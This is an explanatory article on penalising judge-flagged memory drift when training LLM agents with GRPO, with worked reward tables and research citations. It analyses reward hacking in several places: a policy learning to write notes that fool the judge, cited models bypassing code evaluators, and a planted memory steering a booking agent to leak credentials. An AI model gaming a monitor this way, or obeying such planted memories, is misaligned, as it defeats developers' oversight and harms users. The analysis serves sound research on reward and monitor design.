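# Penalising Behaviours a Judge Flags, Such as Memory Drift, in Agents Trained by Reinforcement Learning

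## Agents trained by reward, their memory, and the judge

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks and then making the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward more likely. When the model works as an agent, searching, opening files and running programs on its own over many steps, developers may care how it did the work as well as whether it succeeded. They can use a second language model as a judge to read the record of the work, and subtract reward whenever it reports a fault.

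*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, builds a small agent that compares the animals biologists use to study ageing. The agent reads eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) and takes notes as it goes. One fact it has to keep is that the killifish, a small fish, lives four to six months. Real jobs can run much longer. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) reports that modern agent systems run for hundreds or even thousands of steps.

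Suppose the job takes 400 steps. The agent reads the killifish article at step 20 and writes the lifespan down correctly. Its context, the text the model can take in at one time, fills up and the article drops out. The agent rewrites its notes several times, and at step 350 a note gives the lifespan as four to six years. This is memory drift, in which what an agent has stored gradually departs from what it observed. The judge compares the note with the article and flags the mismatch, and the training program takes half a point off the reward for that attempt.

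### From reward to update

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats the model being trained as a policy, which is a rule that takes the text in front of the agent and gives a probability to each possible next output. An output may be ordinary prose or an action such as a search query.

Training starts with a task. The policy produces an output, and if the output is an action, the environment (such as a search engine or a file system) returns a result, which is added to the text the policy works from. This repeats until the policy gives an answer or runs out of steps. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A scoring rule gives the rollout a number, the reward, which might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some developers also reward progress at individual steps. The algorithm then updates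 the model's parameters to make the outputs in well-rewarded rollouts more probable and those in poorly rewarded rollouts less probable. The policy is not shown an example of a better rollout.

"Well-rewarded" needs a point of comparison. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, typically as large as the policy, to predict the reward that the policy should expect. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares each rollout with other rollouts of the same task. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

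$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout's outputs more likely, a negative one less likely, and the size of the number sets how hard the update pushes.

Here is a made-up group of four attempts at the ageing task. Three reach the right conclusion, and rollout C has the wrong killifish note.

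| Rollout | Answer | Flag | Reward for answer only | Advantage | Reward with 0.5 off per flag | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | no | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| B | right | no | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| C | right | yes | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| D | wrong | no | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.51 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces C exactly as much as A and B. A penalty of half a point is enough to drop C's reward below its group's average, so the update makes C less likely.

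In the basic form of GRPO, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so the penalty makes the hundreds of sensible steps in C a little less likely along with the bad note. It takes many groups before training mainly discourages whatever tends to separate flagged rollouts from unflagged ones. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onward. This ties the penalty more closely to the bad step, but it requires a scorer for every step.

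The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of producing large advantages in groups with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, where the standard deviation is small. A single failure in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of about −3.9, compared with −1 for each failure when half the group fails. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

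### Where an agent keeps what it has found

The simplest memory is the running context, which keeps every action, result and piece of reasoning for the model to read at the next step. Because nothing is removed, the context eventually fills up. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the common approach and objects that the computation required grows with the text, while irrelevant material dilutes the model's attention. *IterResearch* (2025) adds that errors from early exploration stay in the context permanently and interfere with later reasoning.

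*CompactionRL* (2026) describes a system that uses summaries to get round the context limit. When the context is nearly full, the agent summarises its history, then carries on from that summary and the last few turns. The guide by He calls such summaries lossy by design, and warns that an aggressive one can drop a detail whose importance only shows later. A milder measure is to clear out old search results and file contents, which the agent can fetch again if it needs them. An agent can also keep external notes, which it writes to storage outside the context and reads back later, possibly in another session. A judge that reads text could not check the memory of systems that store it as numerical vectors inside the model, a form that Zhang and colleagues contrast with human-readable notes.

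Once the article has left the context, the agent works from its note, so an error in the note can carry into later steps. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs of research agents and observed that later steps often reuse earlier claims as if they were established facts.

Rewarding an agent for the right answer improves its notes only indirectly, because bad notes only sometimes lead to bad answers. *CompactionRL* gives every segment of a rollout, including summaries, the same final reward. *InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that with rewards of this kind, several rollouts can reach the same correct answer and earn the same reward, although one memory holds just the key evidence and another holds it among a lot of distracting material. Since the rewards are equal, they give GRPO no basis for favouring the better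 notes.

An agent can answer a question correctly even when its notes are poor. *AWM* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened with an agent that answers questions about long documents. The researchers gave a separate model only the question and the agent's final notes, and checked whether it could still answer. The notes were not enough for 43 of the 172 questions the agent had answered correctly (25.0%). This share rose to 42.5% when the researchers supplied the relevant pages directly, so that the agent no longer had to search, presumably because an agent that can see the right page has little need of its notes.

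They then trained the agent with GRPO on the final answer alone. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 43.2%, and the share of correct answers with inadequate notes rose slightly, from 17.7% to 19.9%. By another measure the notes improved, since the separate model could answer 42.5% of all questions from them, up from 38.5%. Answer-only training therefore helped the notes somewhat but didn't close the gap between answers and notes. The test checks for missing information rather than false information, so a note with the wrong lifespan for the killifish would pass as long as the question was about mice.

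Successful runs can also contain errors of substance. Of the successful runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, 36.9% contained at least one process error, such as committing to an unsupported claim. *T1* (2026), which describes training agents to work at a computer terminal, reports an extreme case. In one campaign, the context budget did not match the length of the requested summaries, so 98.3% of full-summary attempts failed and the agents were left with a short fragment of their history. The run kept producing rollouts and rewards even as the agents repeated finished work and the average task attempt grew from 22 turns to 30.

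*MEM1* is the best evidence for the opposing view, that rewarding task success alone can teach an agent to manage its memory. Its agent rewrites a single internal state at every turn, and the system discards nearly everything else. Zhou and colleagues trained the agent this way on tasks with two questions, and it learned to manage its memory well enough to handle tasks with sixteen. The design matters because when an agent must answer from its memory, rewarding the answer also trains it to remember, though only the information the question needs.

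### What the judge reads and returns

The judge is usually a language model with a prompt, and the contents of that prompt limit what it can catch. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model using GRPO with groups of sixteen responses and had a much larger model judge them. The judge's prompt described the task and listed generic bad behaviours, but didn't mention the particular loophole that the small model could use. The judge scored each response from 0 to 10.

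A judge needs a source to check a note against. *LazyMem* (2026) trains agents to compress what they store, and its judge compares the compressed version with the source message to grade how faithful it is. The judge also sees the question and the reference answer, so it can separately grade how useful the memory would be. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies research systems in which several agents pass text along. Its judge takes one sentence of an agent's output, looks for relevant passages in that agent's inputs, and tests whether they support the sentence. It labels unsupported sentences as hallucinations and runs further tests on the citations of supported ones. On 50 sentences, the method's labels matched the final human labels 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between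 the method and the final human labels and 0.71 between the two human annotators.

A penalty requires a yes-or-no decision, so a cut-off is needed to turn the judge's score into a flag, the verdict that the behaviour occurred. Wherever the cut-off is set, the judge will flag some rollouts that don't contain the behaviour and miss some that do. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 rollouts contain a real fault.

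| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rollouts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean rollouts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of faulty rollouts that the judge flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean rollouts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Lowering the judge's cut-off score raises both rates. Wong and colleagues set their cut-off at the score that gave a 5% false-positive rate on labelled examples.

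The judge flags only five per cent of clean rollouts, but these account for 45 of the 125 flags in the table, more than a third, because clean rollouts far outnumber faulty ones. If the policy improved until only 20 rollouts in 1,000 were faulty, and the judge still flagged the same shares of faulty and clean work, 49 of its 65 flags would be wrong. Those shares may not hold, because they describe the judge's performance on a particular mix of rollouts, and training changes what the policy writes.

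Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits a flaw in how its reward works to earn a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Recent cases listed by Wong and colleagues include models that used the test data to cheat on machine-learning tasks and models that overrode or bypassed the programs evaluating their code.

Penalising flags gives the policy one more thing to exploit, because a flag is a measurement, and by Goodhart's law a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target. In the killifish case, the agent might learn to reopen the article before it rewrites a figure, or it might learn to write notes that the judge passes while the figure it works from stays wrong. Either change would remove the flag and raise the reward by the same half point.

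## What memory drift is and how well a judge detects it

Researchers use the term "memory drift" for several different things, so a judge needs a definition before it can flag it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines memory drift as the gradual deviation of an agent's stored knowledge from ground truth. The paper proposes an agent memory design called SSGM (Stability and Safety Governed Memory) and describes three forms of drift.

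Semantic drift affects facts and comes mainly from repeated summarising. For example, a user tells an agent "I like mild spicy food". One rewrite changes this to "likes spicy food", a later one to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli. Procedural drift affects methods, as when an agent records a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program and keeps using it. In goal drift, biases that build up in the memory pull the agent's behaviour away from its original instructions. The killifish note, which changed from months to years, is an example of semantic drift. Of these forms, semantic drift is the one a judge can check most directly, because it can compare the note with its source.

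What the agent observed or was told is a more workable standard for a judge than ground truth. If the review article had printed the wrong lifespan, an agent that copied it faithfully would have a false note, but its memory would not have drifted from what it read. A judge with only the record of the run also couldn't detect the error. Lam and colleagues come close to this standard in practice by suggesting a permanent log of raw observations as a stand-in for the truth.

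### Measuring drift as a distance

The SSGM paper measures semantic drift with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The drift after T updates is

$$\delta(M_T, K_{\text{true}}) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(E(M_T),\, E(K_{\text{true}})\big)$$

where M_T is the memory at that point, K_true is the true record, E is the embedding model and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, so drift starts at 0 and grows as the angle widens.

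A distance of this kind can miss a changed digit. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions with two possible answers that differed only in a number. For example, one question asked who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers gave stakes of 20% and 5%. The correct answer's vector should have been closer to the question's than the wrong answer's was. On average, it was closer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

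*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) offers a likely reason. The usual training for these models gives similar vectors to texts that share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" therefore get similar vectors as answers to a question about Australia's capital. Marín treats this as a working hypothesis with some experimental support. If it holds, changing "months" to "years" in the killifish note should barely change the note's vector. The formula also embeds the whole memory at once, which dilutes the change further.

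The measure can also overstate drift. Cutting a page of notes to two accurate lines changes much of the wording and may well increase the distance, so short, correct notes could score as more drifted than long notes with a wrong unit. Lam and colleagues call the distance a proxy, and their proposed tests of SSGM also use language-model judges.

Lam and colleagues also derive a bound on how drift accumulates. If each rewrite adds at most ε of error, T rewrites add at most Tε. An agent that corrects its memory against the log every N rewrites can accumulate only about Nε between corrections, however long it runs. With 40 rewrites and a correction after every fifth, the bound falls from 40ε to about 5ε. The result assumes that each correction removes all but a small constant error, and they leave the testing to later work.

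There is good evidence that repeatedly rewriting memories makes them less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write lessons from correct solutions to puzzles about inferring the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. They then tested the model on 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory. Its average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one pass of updating the lessons, and 38.5% after ten passes. Choosing puzzles that the model could already solve inflates the no-memory figure, but the fall between the first and tenth passes doesn't depend on that choice.

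In a related test on 19 puzzles, lessons written from all the solutions at once left accuracy at 100%, but lessons updated after every puzzle reduced it to 52.6% by the tenth round. The solutions were correct in both conditions, which suggests that the rewriting caused the drop. These experiments measure how useful the notes are rather than how faithful they are. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so the experiments show that drift arises without any reward that encourages it.

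### Telling drift from similar faults

Several other things can happen to a memory that look like drift in a record of the run.

| What happened | Killifish example | Memory drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The article gives months; after several rewrites the note gives years | Yes |
| Justified revision | The agent reads a correction to the article and changes the figure to match | No |
| Harmless compression | "Four to six months" becomes "under a year", which is all the task needs | No |
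| Omission | The lifespan disappears from the notes | Only if what remains is misleading |
| Invented fact | The agent never read a lifespan and writes one down | No, it was wrong from the start |
| Outdated fact | The note matches the article, but newer research has replaced the figure | No |
| Correct memory ignored | The note gives months and the agent answers in years | No |

A justified revision can change the text in exactly the same way as drift. To tell them apart, the judge has to see what the agent read between the two versions. Lam and colleagues describe telling drift from an update as an open problem. They warn that a filter that rejects anything in conflict with the existing memory could stop an agent from recording a user's new address.

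Omission is harder to distinguish from drift. In the spicy-food example, the first rewrite only drops the word "mild", but the shortened note already suggests the wrong dishes. A reasonable rule is to count an omission as drift when the shortened note supports a conclusion that the source does not.

A wrong answer is poor evidence that the stored memory is at fault. *EvalMem* (2026) tests separately whether a memory system stored a fact, whether it retrieved the fact, and whether the model could answer when given the right evidence. Across seven systems answering questions about long conversations, retrieval faults contributed to wrong answers on 22.1% of all questions, storage faults (such as missing, ambiguous or wrong entries) on 7.7%, and faults in producing the answer on 6.5%. One wrong answer could involve several faults.

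A basic search by the evaluator found 70.2% of the facts that were in the store, while a more thorough search found 95.6%. A judge that relied on the basic search would report many facts as lost when the agent still had them.

### Three hard cases

If an agent wrongly records that killifish live four to six years but correctly answers a question about mice, the rollout still contains drift, because the definition concerns the memory, not the outcome. The note could also mislead the agent in a later session. Someone who cares only about this answer could still fairly object to penalising the drift.

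A lesson that has become too vague is harder to classify. *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page about the puzzle experiments, shows two versions of the same lesson. In the first, the instruction is to compute a measure such as "max size" and edit the matching objects. By the fiftieth version, it is to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute". Nothing in the later version is false, but a solver can no longer tell what to measure. Under the rule above this is a harmful omission rather than drift, although many people would call it drift and Lam and colleagues' account of lost nuance would probably cover it. A judge told to look for contradictions would pass the lesson, and one told to look for lost information would flag it, so whoever writes the prompt has to decide whether the judge should flag such omissions.

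The last case comes from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A user has a 5-gallon fish tank, talks at length about a new 20-gallon one, and mentions once in passing a small tank set up for a friend's child. Asked how many tanks there are, including the child's, the model answers two instead of three, even though the full conversations are in its context. Fan and colleagues call this "state drift", which they define as acting on a stale or incomplete version of a fact that is present in the context. No stored record has changed, however, so the definition used here counts this as ignoring a correct memory, not as memory drift. If the agent had earlier summarised the conversations as "the user has two tanks", the same wrong answer would have come from a drifted memory.

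### The behaviour, its trace and the flag

These cases require a distinction between the behaviour, the trace and the flag. The behaviour is storing and working from information that no longer matches what the agent observed. The trace is the resulting text, such as the note at step 350 that gives the killifish lifespan in years. The flag is the judge's verdict after reading that text.

Memory drift, a visible trace of an error, and a flag from the judge can each occur without the others. The agent may keep a wrong figure in a file that the judge never receives, which leaves the judge no trace to find. A note may contain a slip that the agent corrects against the article before using it, which leaves a trace of an error that never affected the work. The judge may also flag a correct note because it compared the note with a passage about another species.

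How to interpret a judge's true-positive rate depends on how often drift leaves a visible trace. Suppose that 100 rollouts contain drift, 90 of them leave a visible trace, and the judge flags 80% of those, or 72 rollouts. If the policy changes so that only 45 leave a visible trace, the same judge flags 36, half as many, although the agent drifts as often as before and the judge still flags 80% of visible drift.

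### How reliable drift labels are

Fan and colleagues provide the most detailed test of drift labels, though for state drift rather than memory drift. They used a version of the LongMemEval benchmark that puts every conversation needed for the answer into the prompt, so that a failure to find the evidence could not explain a mistake. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 306 questions and got 36 wrong. Judges then assigned a cause to each failure by working through an ordered list:

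1. If the needed fact was absent from the context, the cause is retrieval.
2. If the reference answer was itself unclear, the benchmark is at fault.
3. If the output does not address what the question asked for, the cause is comprehension.
4. If the answer is right but in the wrong format, the cause is a format mismatch.
5. If the model should have declined to answer and made something up, the cause is failed abstention.
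6. If the model used the current value and then reasoned badly, the cause is reasoning.

A failure can count as drift only if no step rules it out and the output matches a stale or wrongly applied version of an available fact. The judge must also cite evidence that the newer version was still in force, so that it doesn't mislabel an agent that follows a genuine revision. The researchers drop cases where the evidence supports no label.

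Two judges from different model families, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o, applied the same instructions to the 36 failures. The published rates imply the following counts.

| | GPT-4o: drift | GPT-4o: other cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4: drift | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4: other cause | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 36 |

Fan and colleagues count only the 16 cases (44.4%) that both judges flagged, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 60%. Either judge alone would have given a higher figure. The two judges agreed on 69.4% of all cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37. When the same DeepSeek judge ran twice with the same prompt and a sampling temperature of zero, its verdicts still differed on 22% of the failures. If a developer used such a judge in training, the penalty for the same rollout could vary between zero and half a point from one pass to another.

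Fan and colleagues asked judges why the model had used the wrong value, for example because it appeared more prominently in the conversation or because the model had failed to apply a revision. On three benchmarks, agreement between passes by the same judge model was at or barely above chance, with kappa from 0.00 to 0.09. A developer may therefore learn from the label that something went wrong but get little guidance on what to fix.

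An appendix compares the judge with two human annotators on 12 failures, half of them chosen because judges had disputed them. The annotators answered fixed questions, such as whether the correct fact was in the context, and the researchers derived the labels from their answers. The judge had labelled six of the 12 failures as drift, while one annotator's answers led to one drift label and the other's to three. The annotators' labels matched each other in 10 cases, but matched the judge's in only seven and five.

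In five cases, both annotators chose the same label and the judge chose a different one. Some of these were answers that named a person where a date was needed, which the judge labelled as drift and the annotators as a format mismatch. Fan and colleagues regard such cases as disagreements about category boundaries, and note that requiring two judges to agree corrects this one. That seems fair, but a penalty based on a single judge would lack the correction. Twelve deliberately difficult cases are also too few to estimate an error rate, but they support Fan and colleagues' weaker conclusion that the judge's drift rates are upper bounds.

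The annotators also described six failures in their own words before seeing the categories, and every description fitted an existing category. This gives the categories some support, although the researcher who matched the descriptions to them already knew the categories.

Judges do much better when they only have to decide whether an answer is correct. *STALE* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that a memory is out of date, found 95.8% agreement between a judge and human labels on 240 responses, with a kappa of 0.92. People can also agree on types of memory error when the categories are clear enough. In Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya's *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, three annotators sorted 500 questions into four types of error, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.91. One of these types, confabulation, occurs even when the correct answer is in the context. Drift seems hard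 to judge because the judge has to trace a fault to its cause as well as check an answer against a key.

A judge can agree with human labels in most cases and still raise many false flags. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audited a judge that decided whether an agent's memory had made its response unsafe. The judge agreed with the human labels on 90.6% of 855 cases. It flagged all 81 real cases, but also 80 that the human annotator considered clean. Those 80 were only 10.3% of the clean cases, but they made up about half of the judge's flags.

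The errors may also be systematic. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) had six other models review 100 verdicts by its judge on a memory system. The majority upheld nearly all the verdicts of correct, wrong and abstained, but changed 19 of the 24 verdicts of "partial". The judge had been using "partial" for incomplete answers, though it had been instructed to use the word only for contaminated ones. This resembles confusing omission with drift, and more examples wouldn't average it out. If such a judge mistook a short note for a corrupted one during training, it would penalise the policy for brevity.

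### Rerunning the agent with a memory changed

One can change a memory and see whether the agent acts differently, instead of asking a judge whether the memory looks faulty. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for memories that an attacker has planted or that otherwise mislead an agent. The paper uses "memory drift" to mean that such a memory changes the agent's course of action and the outcome.

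One of their examples is an agent that books flights. It retrieves five memories, including an odd-looking one that is harmless and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. The agent sends the user's credentials to that address and reports a successful booking. Only changing the routine-looking memory prevents the leak. To find such memories, Pan and colleagues use the following procedure:

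1. Save the agent's state just before an action, then let it continue to the end with its retrieved memories unchanged.
2. Return to the saved state and have a language model neutralise one memory, removing suspected harmful instructions while keeping the harmless content. Run the agent to the end again with the same random seed.
3. Have a language model extract the first action from each run into a fixed format. A program compares the two and records a 1 if the tool, its arguments or the planned order of execution differ.
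4. Compare the outcomes. Record a 1 if neutralising the memory stopped a successful attack, another if it removed a rule violation, and another if it turned a failed task into a successful one.
5. Repeat the paired runs three times and take the majority result for each of the four entries.

The result is the memory drift score,

$$\mathrm{MDS} = (y_{\text{act}},\, y_{\text{att}},\, y_{\text{vio}},\, y_{\text{task}})$$

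whose entries stand for a changed action, a removed attack, a removed violation and a recovered task. In the booking example, neutralising the harmless memory would leave all four at 0, while neutralising the one with the payment address would set at least the first two to 1.

Pan and colleagues considered using a judge for the comparison in step 3 because it could recognise differently worded actions as equivalent. They chose deterministic matching instead because the fixed format makes it reproducible and means it takes much less compute. Persuasive wording in the agent's explanation also can't affect the comparison. The procedure still relies on language models to extract the actions and rewrite the memories, and errors in either step would affect the score.

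Each memory requires another run, which is too slow for an agent in use. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to predict the score from what is known before the action, and compared it with leading language models given the same information. On three benchmarks with an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the best of these language models, Claude Opus 5 with a few worked examples, found 40% to 56% of the harmful memories when allowed to flag 10% of the harmless ones. The trained model found 55% to 73% under the same limit. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because the correct labels came from the same procedure that produced its training data. The results still suggest that reading a memory is a weak way to predict what it will make an agent do.

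The score captures only some memory drift. The procedure changes one memory at a time, so if two notes contain the same wrong lifespan, correcting only one may change nothing. Its rewriting step is designed to find harmful instructions, not ordinary factual errors. A developer could adapt it by restoring the killifish figure from the article and rerunning the agent from step 350. That would show whether the error affected the work, but when the question is about mice, the score would probably be zero even though the note is wrong.

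## What a reward of success minus penalties pays for

Let S be 1 when a rollout succeeds and 0 when it fails, and let F be 1 when the judge flags it and 0 when it doesn't. The combined reward is

$$R = S - \lambda F$$

where the penalty weight λ is the reward that one flag costs. In the killifish example λ was 0.5, so a failure that was also flagged would earn −0.5.

Training pushes the policy towards a higher average reward. If the policy succeeds at rate s and drifts in a share d of its rollouts, and the judge has true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, that average is

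$$E[R] = s - \lambda\,\big[\,d\,t + (1-d)\,f\,\big]$$

The bracket is the flag rate, which includes both the drift the judge catches and the clean work it flags by mistake. The agent can raise its reward by drifting less, which reduces d, or by drifting in ways the judge misses, which reduces t.

### Four strategies at different penalty weights

Here is an invented example. An agent succeeds in 70% of its rollouts and its notes drift in 40% of them. The judge flags 80% of the drifting rollouts and 5% of the clean ones. Training could leave the agent as it is, or move it to one of these strategies:

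- Repair: the agent reopens the article before it rewrites a figure. The drift stops, but the extra steps bring success down to 65%.
- Evasion: the agent drifts as often as before and succeeds as often as before, but writes its notes so that the judge flags only 10% of the drifting rollouts.
- Keeping no notes: the judge has nothing to flag, and success falls to 30%.

| Strategy | Success | Flag rate | Reward at λ = 0.5 | λ = 3 | λ = 8 |
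|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying on | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 | −0.35 | −2.10 |
| Repair | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.625 | **0.50** | 0.25 |
| Evasion | 0.70 | 0.07 | **0.665** | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Keeping no notes | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

At λ = 0.5, repair gets a higher reward than carrying on, as the developer intended, but evasion gets a higher reward than either. Repair gets the highest reward only when λ is between 2.5 and 7. Above 7, the penalties for false flags on 5% of clean rollouts outweigh the 35-point gain in success from the notes, so the agent maximises its reward by writing nothing down.

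Few developers would start with a λ of 3, which makes one flag lower the reward as much as three failures. They also can't calculate the right range for λ in advance, because it depends on how often the judge would flag a way of writing that the policy hasn't yet learned.

A memory system can look accurate by keeping almost no notes. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared several memory systems on a benchmark of long conversations. AtomMem had the highest accuracy for the entries it extracted, 87.5%, but it captured only 0.28% of what it should have. A judge that looked only for false notes would have had little to flag. Very heavy penalties can push training toward a similar result, and Wong and colleagues count runs that collapse into wrong answers as gaming the monitor.

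The strategy with the highest average reward would win if the policy tried them all, but training can only reinforce what the policy actually produces. Many training recipes also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Under that penalty, the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. An output that the original model almost never produced therefore needs a much higher reward to become common. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that recent recipes for agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave this penalty out. A policy trained without it is less constrained to keep the original model's behaviours, whether good or bad.

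### When a penalty can make repair win

Let c be the success that repair gives up compared with evasion, here 0.05, and let t_E be the share of evasive drift that the judge still flags. Repair brings the flag rate down to f, while evasion leaves it at d·t_E + (1 − d)·f. Subtracting one average reward from the other shows that repair earns more when

$$\lambda\, d\,(t_E - f) > c$$

With the numbers above, this is λ × 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.05) > 0.05, or λ > 2.5.

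If the judge flags evasive drift less often than clean work, t_E − f is negative. The left side is then negative too, and if repair lowers the success rate, no λ gives repair a higher reward than evasion. Raising λ increases the gap in evasion's favour.

This can happen even if the judge catches some of the evasion, as long as evasion draws fewer flags than honest work. A judge may flag an honest correction as drift, and notes written to look consistent would avoid that flag.

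A better judge changes the outcome more than a bigger penalty does. If the false-positive rate in the example were 1% instead of 5%, repair would get the highest reward for any λ from about 1.4 to 35. If the judge flagged 30% of evasive drift instead of 10%, repair would get a higher reward than evasion once λ passed 0.5.

These comparisons assume that the policy can find a way of writing that lowers t. Wong and colleagues simulated a judge whose errors were random, so no way of writing could lower t. They calculated that if the judge was 90% accurate, cheating would earn 0.8 on average and honest attempts about 1.25.

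### When repair also raises success

Repair may not lower the success rate, since an agent with accurate notes could well answer more questions correctly. If repair raises success from 70% to 75%, for example, c is −0.05. Repair then earns more reward than evasion at every λ, including zero, as long as the judge flags evasive drift at least as often as clean work.

Even if repair wins without a penalty, adding one should help the policy learn to repair its notes sooner, because success is a weak signal of drift. For repair to add five points of success when 40% of rollouts drift, a drifting rollout must be 12.5 points less likely to succeed than a clean one. The same rollout is 75 points more likely to be flagged. In a group of eight rollouts, flags therefore separate drifting rollouts from clean ones much more reliably than answers do.

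A heavy penalty can still backfire in this case. If the judge flags 2% of evasive drift and 5% of clean work, repair has a higher expected reward than evasion only while λ is below about 4.2.

The *TRUSTMEM* experiments are good evidence that the favourable case occurs. The agent reads a long text in chunks, and after each chunk it can add, revise or delete notes. A second language model, the verifier, checks each update against the chunk and the earlier notes. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for keeping the important new information, leaving valid old notes intact and adding nothing unsupported. The reward for an update is

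$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{act}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{ver}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{eff}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{type}}$$

Here R_task measures how well a separate model answers questions from the final notes, and R_ver is the verifier's score. The other terms reward edits that run without error (R_act), short notes (R_eff) and specific content (R_type). Rewarding a score of v is the same as penalising 1 − v, apart from a constant that cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. Because the verifier also checks for missing information, an agent that stops keeping notes loses points.

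Yang and colleagues also compare the highest- and lowest-scored of the eight candidate updates for each chunk. If the gap is large enough, they train the policy to prefer the higher-scored one.

| Training | Average task score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 66.3 |
| Verifier's score as a plain reward, without ranking | 60.3 |
| Without the verifier reward | 58.7 |

The task score doesn't come from the verifier, so evasion alone can't explain the gain of 7.6 points. The run with the plain reward, the closest equivalent to a flag penalty, scored only 1.6 points more than the run without the verifier reward. Most of the benefit seems to have come from ranking updates against each other, which only requires the verifier to put them in the right order. Yang and colleagues chose ranking partly because the size of the verifier's scores may be poorly calibrated.

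They also report that their agent makes fewer memory errors than any rival, with omissions in 8.08% of updates and corrupted facts in 0.14%. GPT-4o-mini counted these errors using criteria much like the verifier's, so the task scores are the stronger evidence.

### What GRPO does to the penalty weight

So far λ has been a fixed price, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and this can cancel λ out. Suppose all eight rollouts of a task succeed and the judge flags two. The unflagged ones earn 1 and the flagged ones 1 − λ. The flagged rewards lie 0.75λ below the group's average, and the standard deviation is 0.433λ. Dividing one by the other gives an advantage of −1.73 for the flagged rollouts and +0.58 for the rest, whether λ is 0.1 or 1. (Some software calculates the standard deviation with n − 1, which gives −1.62 and +0.54, but λ still cancels.)

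λ does matter in a group with both successes and failures. The table compares the group above with one that has four unflagged successes, two flagged successes and two unflagged failures.

| Group | Rollout | Advantage at λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed | Unflagged success | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| | Flagged success | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Mixed | Unflagged success | +0.65 | +0.90 | +1.00 |
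| | Flagged success | +0.42 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| | Unflagged failure | −1.72 | −1.51 | −1.00 |

With λ = 0.1, training reinforces flagged successes in the mixed group, but in the all-success group it discourages them as strongly as it discourages failures in the mixed group. A small λ is therefore a mild penalty only on tasks that the policy sometimes fails. All eight rollouts succeed in about 6% of groups if the policy succeeds 70% of the time on a task, and in 66% if it succeeds 95% of the time. As the policy improves, more of its training signal therefore comes from flags, however small λ is.

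The same thing happens on tasks that are too hard. If all eight rollouts fail and the judge flags two, the flagged rollouts get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, so the policy learns only to avoid being flagged when it fails.

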